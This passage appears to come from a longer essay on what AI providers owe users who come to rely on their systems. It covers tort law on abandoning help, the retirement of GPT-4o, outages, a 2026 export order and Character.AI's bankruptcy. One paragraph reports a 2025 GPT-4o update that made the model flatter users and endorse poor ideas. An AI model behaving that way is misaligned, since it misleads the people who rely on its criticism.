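Delayed deletion and planted errors protect users only while the product is running. A provider may later want to retire the system, replace the model behind it or stop paying for the servers. By then some users will have no accountant, backup or skill to return to.

By default, the law allows anyone who voluntarily takes a precaution to stop. The Erie Railroad could have withdrawn its watchman if it took reasonable care to tell travellers first.

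### When a helper may stop

A comment on section 323 of the second Restatement, quoted in full in the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Unglo v. Bishop David Zubik* (2011), normally allows a helper to stop at any time, even out of "mere caprice" or dislike. That freedom ends if the help has left the person worse off than before it began, either because it increased the danger or because the person relied on it and passed up other help. The helper must then take reasonable care to end the service without unreasonable risk, or continue until that is possible.

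*Unglo* shows how strictly a court can read this. A priest had sexually abused Michael Unglo as a child. After Unglo attempted suicide in 2008, the Diocese of Pittsburgh began paying for his psychiatric treatment. In early 2010 it told him it would make one last payment of $75,000. A psychotherapist warned the diocese in April that he still needed treatment, and he killed himself a month later. A trial court dismissed his estate's claim, and the Superior Court of Pennsylvania upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that the diocese had not made his position worse, because he had been suicidal before it began to help.

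The opinion does not discuss whether he would have found treatment elsewhere if the diocese had never paid, which might have been a better argument. That argument is the natural one for users who have given up a safeguard. A woman who stopped asking her pharmacist because an app checked her medicines has passed up other help, so the app's maker cannot simply switch the app off. The maker would probably owe nothing under this rule to a user who never had a pharmacist, though Goodin's argument from vulnerability would still support warning that user.

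Section 324 covers people who take charge of someone too helpless to protect himself. They are liable if they stop helping and leave him "in a worse position than when the actor took charge", as quoted in *Filter v. McCabe* (Bucks County Court of Common Pleas, 1998). According to LawShelf's *Aid In Emergency*, some states go further and forbid a rescuer to abandon a rescue at all. Few chatbot users are that helpless. An anaesthetised patient whose breathing an AI system controls would be, though the hospital would usually be the one in charge of him.

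A provider can give warning before it retires a system or changes the system's behaviour, because it chooses the date. An outage or a government order can come without notice, so any preparation for those has to be made beforehand.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a people-pleasing style. Their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI did so in less than 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that users would get plenty of notice if the company ever retired the model.

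On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that it had restored the model because some users "needed more time to transition key use cases", and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, and those who had stayed with it that long would probably find it hardest to leave.

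Fifteen days' notice is enough for a novelist who used GPT-4o to brainstorm plots, but it is short for someone who had stopped seeing a therapist because GPT-4o was easier to talk to, since finding another therapist can take months. OpenAI could reply that everyone already had warning from the events of August. But users may equally have learned from the model's return that protest works.

OpenAI lets business and university customers turn on selected older models "for a limited transition period" while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This overlap lets a customer compare both models on its own work before it has to depend on the new one. Individuals who rely on a model for something important need this overlap as much as businesses do.

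### Changes nobody announces

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse poor ideas. The company began to undo the update within days, and later acknowledged that it had not announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. Anyone who used ChatGPT to look for flaws in a business plan could no longer rely on its criticism, and did not know this.

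An update that reduces a system's errors can still do harm if more of the remaining errors occur where users don't check. Suppose a pharmacy's AI system makes 50 mistakes a year, 40 of them with handwritten doses. The pharmacist knows this, so she checks only those and catches 90 percent of the mistakes there, leaving 14 uncaught overall. An update then cuts the total to 30, but only five involve handwriting, and the other 25 come from confusing drugs with similar names. If she goes on checking as before, she misses between 25 and 26 mistakes a year, nearly twice as many as before the update, even though the provider's tests would show a 40 percent improvement.

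A provider should therefore announce changes in the pattern of errors as well as in the overall error rate. It cannot describe every small adjustment, and customers would ignore the messages if it tried. A sensible rule is to announce any change that would lead a careful user to check different things.

Cost cutting can also make a product worse while the service stays up. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a popular service for chatting with AI characters, degraded its product to save money before it went bankrupt. A company in that position has a reason not to tell users about the decline at the time they most need to know.

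### Outages

One morning in November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut people off from ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, so a firm that kept one as a backup for the other had no backup.

Providers cannot give notice of a particular outage, but they can tell customers how often outages happen and which other services are likely to fail at the same time. They can also make an outage obvious to users. If a drug-safety app loses its connection and shows no alerts, a user may think the drug is safe. It is easy to add a message saying that checking is unavailable and that she should ask the pharmacist.

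### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order restricting access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to "abruptly disable" both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic apologised and kept its other models available. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

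A reasonable provider obeys a lawful order, so stopping that evening was hardly careless in itself. Few software companies know their users' nationalities, and Anthropic could not have found them out in an evening, so a customer would struggle to argue that it should have cut off only foreign users.

A provider should prepare for such an order before it arrives. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised businesses to identify internal tools, sales platforms and other systems that called the two models, and to consider rerouting them. A provider could help by letting customers name a fallback model in advance. It should also disclose any switch to a weaker model, because customers would notice an interruption but might not notice the switch. A developer who had stopped reviewing Fable's code needs to know that a different model is now writing it.

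### How long notice should run

Notice is long enough if users can restore their protection before the service ends. The time this takes varies a great deal:

| What the user gave up | What restoring it involves | Rough notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| A paper diary | Copying out appointments | A few days |
| A separate copy of the accounts | Exporting the data and testing that the copy works | Two to four weeks |
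| An accountant | Finding one and handing over the files | One to three months, avoiding tax deadlines |
| A second pharmacist | Recruiting and training | About three months |
| A bookkeeper's eye for errors | Regular practice while the system still runs | Six months or more |

These are estimates, and the last is little more than a guess. Even Pedersen and colleagues, who tested doctors in Norway after taking their AI away, did not measure how quickly a lost skill returns. Someone who never learned the skill needs teaching, and no realistic notice period would be long enough for that, so the provider would do better to help her find another safeguard.

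Short notice can cause a lot of harm. In the earlier pharmacy example, staff who were out of practice and had nobody to check their work made mistakes in 8 percent of prescriptions, while 1.5 percent got through with mistakes under the old arrangement. The pharmacy fills about 190 prescriptions a week. If it needs 12 weeks to hire a second pharmacist and get its staff back into practice, but gets only two weeks' notice, it is unprotected for ten weeks. At about 12.5 extra mistakes a week, it would make about 125 extra mistakes in that time, almost as many as the old arrangement let through in a year. The true figure would be somewhat lower because the staff would improve as they practised.

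Providers should not base the notice period on the average user, because some users need longer to prepare. If most pharmacies could be ready in four weeks but one in ten needs twelve, six weeks' notice would leave that tenth without the system before they are ready. The provider can extend the deadline for everyone or keep the service running only for those who ask.

A useful notice gives the date, explains how users can export their data, and lists every protection that will stop, including ones they may have forgotten, such as a drug-interaction check that runs in the background. It also lists the errors the system has been catching, so that users know which of their own safeguards to restore first. The notice has to reach the people who rely on the system, such as a patient's sister who stopped visiting because of it, and not only the hospital's purchasing department.

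Many people ignore such emails. Software companies sometimes switch an old service off for an hour or two before retiring it, so that anyone who still depends on it finds out while the company can still restore it. A pharmacy could use a planned interruption to rehearse working without the system, with an experienced pharmacist on hand.

### Implants without a manufacturer

The company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent a 60-pixel picture to electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received one. One patient, Terry Byland, could see people's movements and the white stripes of a crosswalk.

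*Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that in July 2019 the maker of an eye implant wrote to users that it would stop making the device but would continue support for years. By March 2020 the company had run out of money and laid off most of its staff, but did not tell users. Some found out when they had a medical problem and nobody answered the phone. Ross Doerr, whose doctor wanted to investigate a possible brain tumour, could not find out whether he could safely have an MRI scan. The company still had some spare glasses and video processors, but most users apparently learned of them only after the reporters began asking questions.

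When Second Sight ended support, its patients still had the implants in their eyes. Before his operation, Doerr could have had an MRI without tracking down a manufacturer. The 2019 letter had also led patients to expect support at a time when they might have looked for other specialists who understood the device. These facts count against the argument Second Sight could make under the comment on section 323, that its patients had been blind before and were no worse off without support.

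*Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a consensus definition of abandonment, developed by Michael Okun's group. The definition includes a company's failure to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, and its failure to deal with immediate safety needs. AI providers could give their systems a labelled lifetime too. If a hospital buys an AI scan reader with support until at least June 2030, it can use that date to decide whether to let its second radiologist go.

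AI users can switch to another website, while Doerr could not replace his eye implant that way. But the most useful thing Second Sight could have given him was a page of safety information for his doctors, and many AI users likewise most need information about what the system was doing for them.

### Would a duty discourage help?

Fewer people would start helping if they could never stop. The diocese might not have paid for any treatment if it had expected to be liable for Unglo's care indefinitely. LawShelf gives a similar reason for Good Samaritan statutes, which protect doctors who help strangers. A start-up might never release a health app if it feared having to run it forever, and people without a doctor would lose the most.

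This is a good argument against a duty to keep a service running forever, but the law does not impose one. Giving twelve weeks' notice costs about 2 percent as much as running the service for ten more years, and customers usually keep paying during the notice period. The provider can also plan for that period and include its cost in the price.

The objection still has some force for people who charge nothing. A student who publishes a free medication reminder app cannot pay for three months of servers after her grant ends. She can say at the start that the app may stop at any time and that nobody should depend on it alone. If she means it and does not advertise otherwise, she has done little to make people rely on the app and should owe them little beyond a warning when she can give one.

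Giving notice can also hurt a struggling company. If Second Sight had announced in 2019 that it might soon fail, investors and staff might have left sooner, and patients would have lost support earlier. That risk could justify some delay while a rescue is realistic, but not a letter promising years of support.

### When the money runs out

A bankrupt company may be unable to meet either duty, because it may have nobody left to send a notice and no money to keep the service running. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. Users could export their data. The company said it "intended" to warn subscribers before changing paid features, but did not promise to.

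In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that a bid of more than $32 million had won the platform and that existing users would keep their characters and chats. The sale still needed approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. Accounts of under-18s will not transfer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that state attorneys general counted 2.1 million such accounts in the United States and opposed the sale over children's privacy. Leaving the accounts out protects that privacy, but the buyer will not preserve the service for those children, so someone else would have to help any who still depend on it.

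The sale also limits what users can claim. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Morgan Lewis (2026) calls such sales one of the most common tools in American bankruptcy. A user harmed by the old company would generally have to claim against what is left of it, alongside its other creditors, rather than against the buyer. The court approved the sale procedure on 4 November and set a deadline of 18 November for most objections, so users had two weeks to find a lawyer. A user who had only lost touch with friends would have had little to object to yet. The buyer would still be responsible for its own conduct. If it encouraged people to rely on the characters and then closed the service overnight, it would be in the same position as any other provider.

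If a provider fails and no one buys it, only arrangements made while it was solvent can help its customers. A provider that sells a hospital an AI system to replace its second radiologist could put enough money to run the system for three months into an independent account, to be released if the company fails. It could also give the hospital regular copies of its data in a format that other software can read. Both arrangements add to the price, which the hospital can weigh against the cost of keeping the radiologist.
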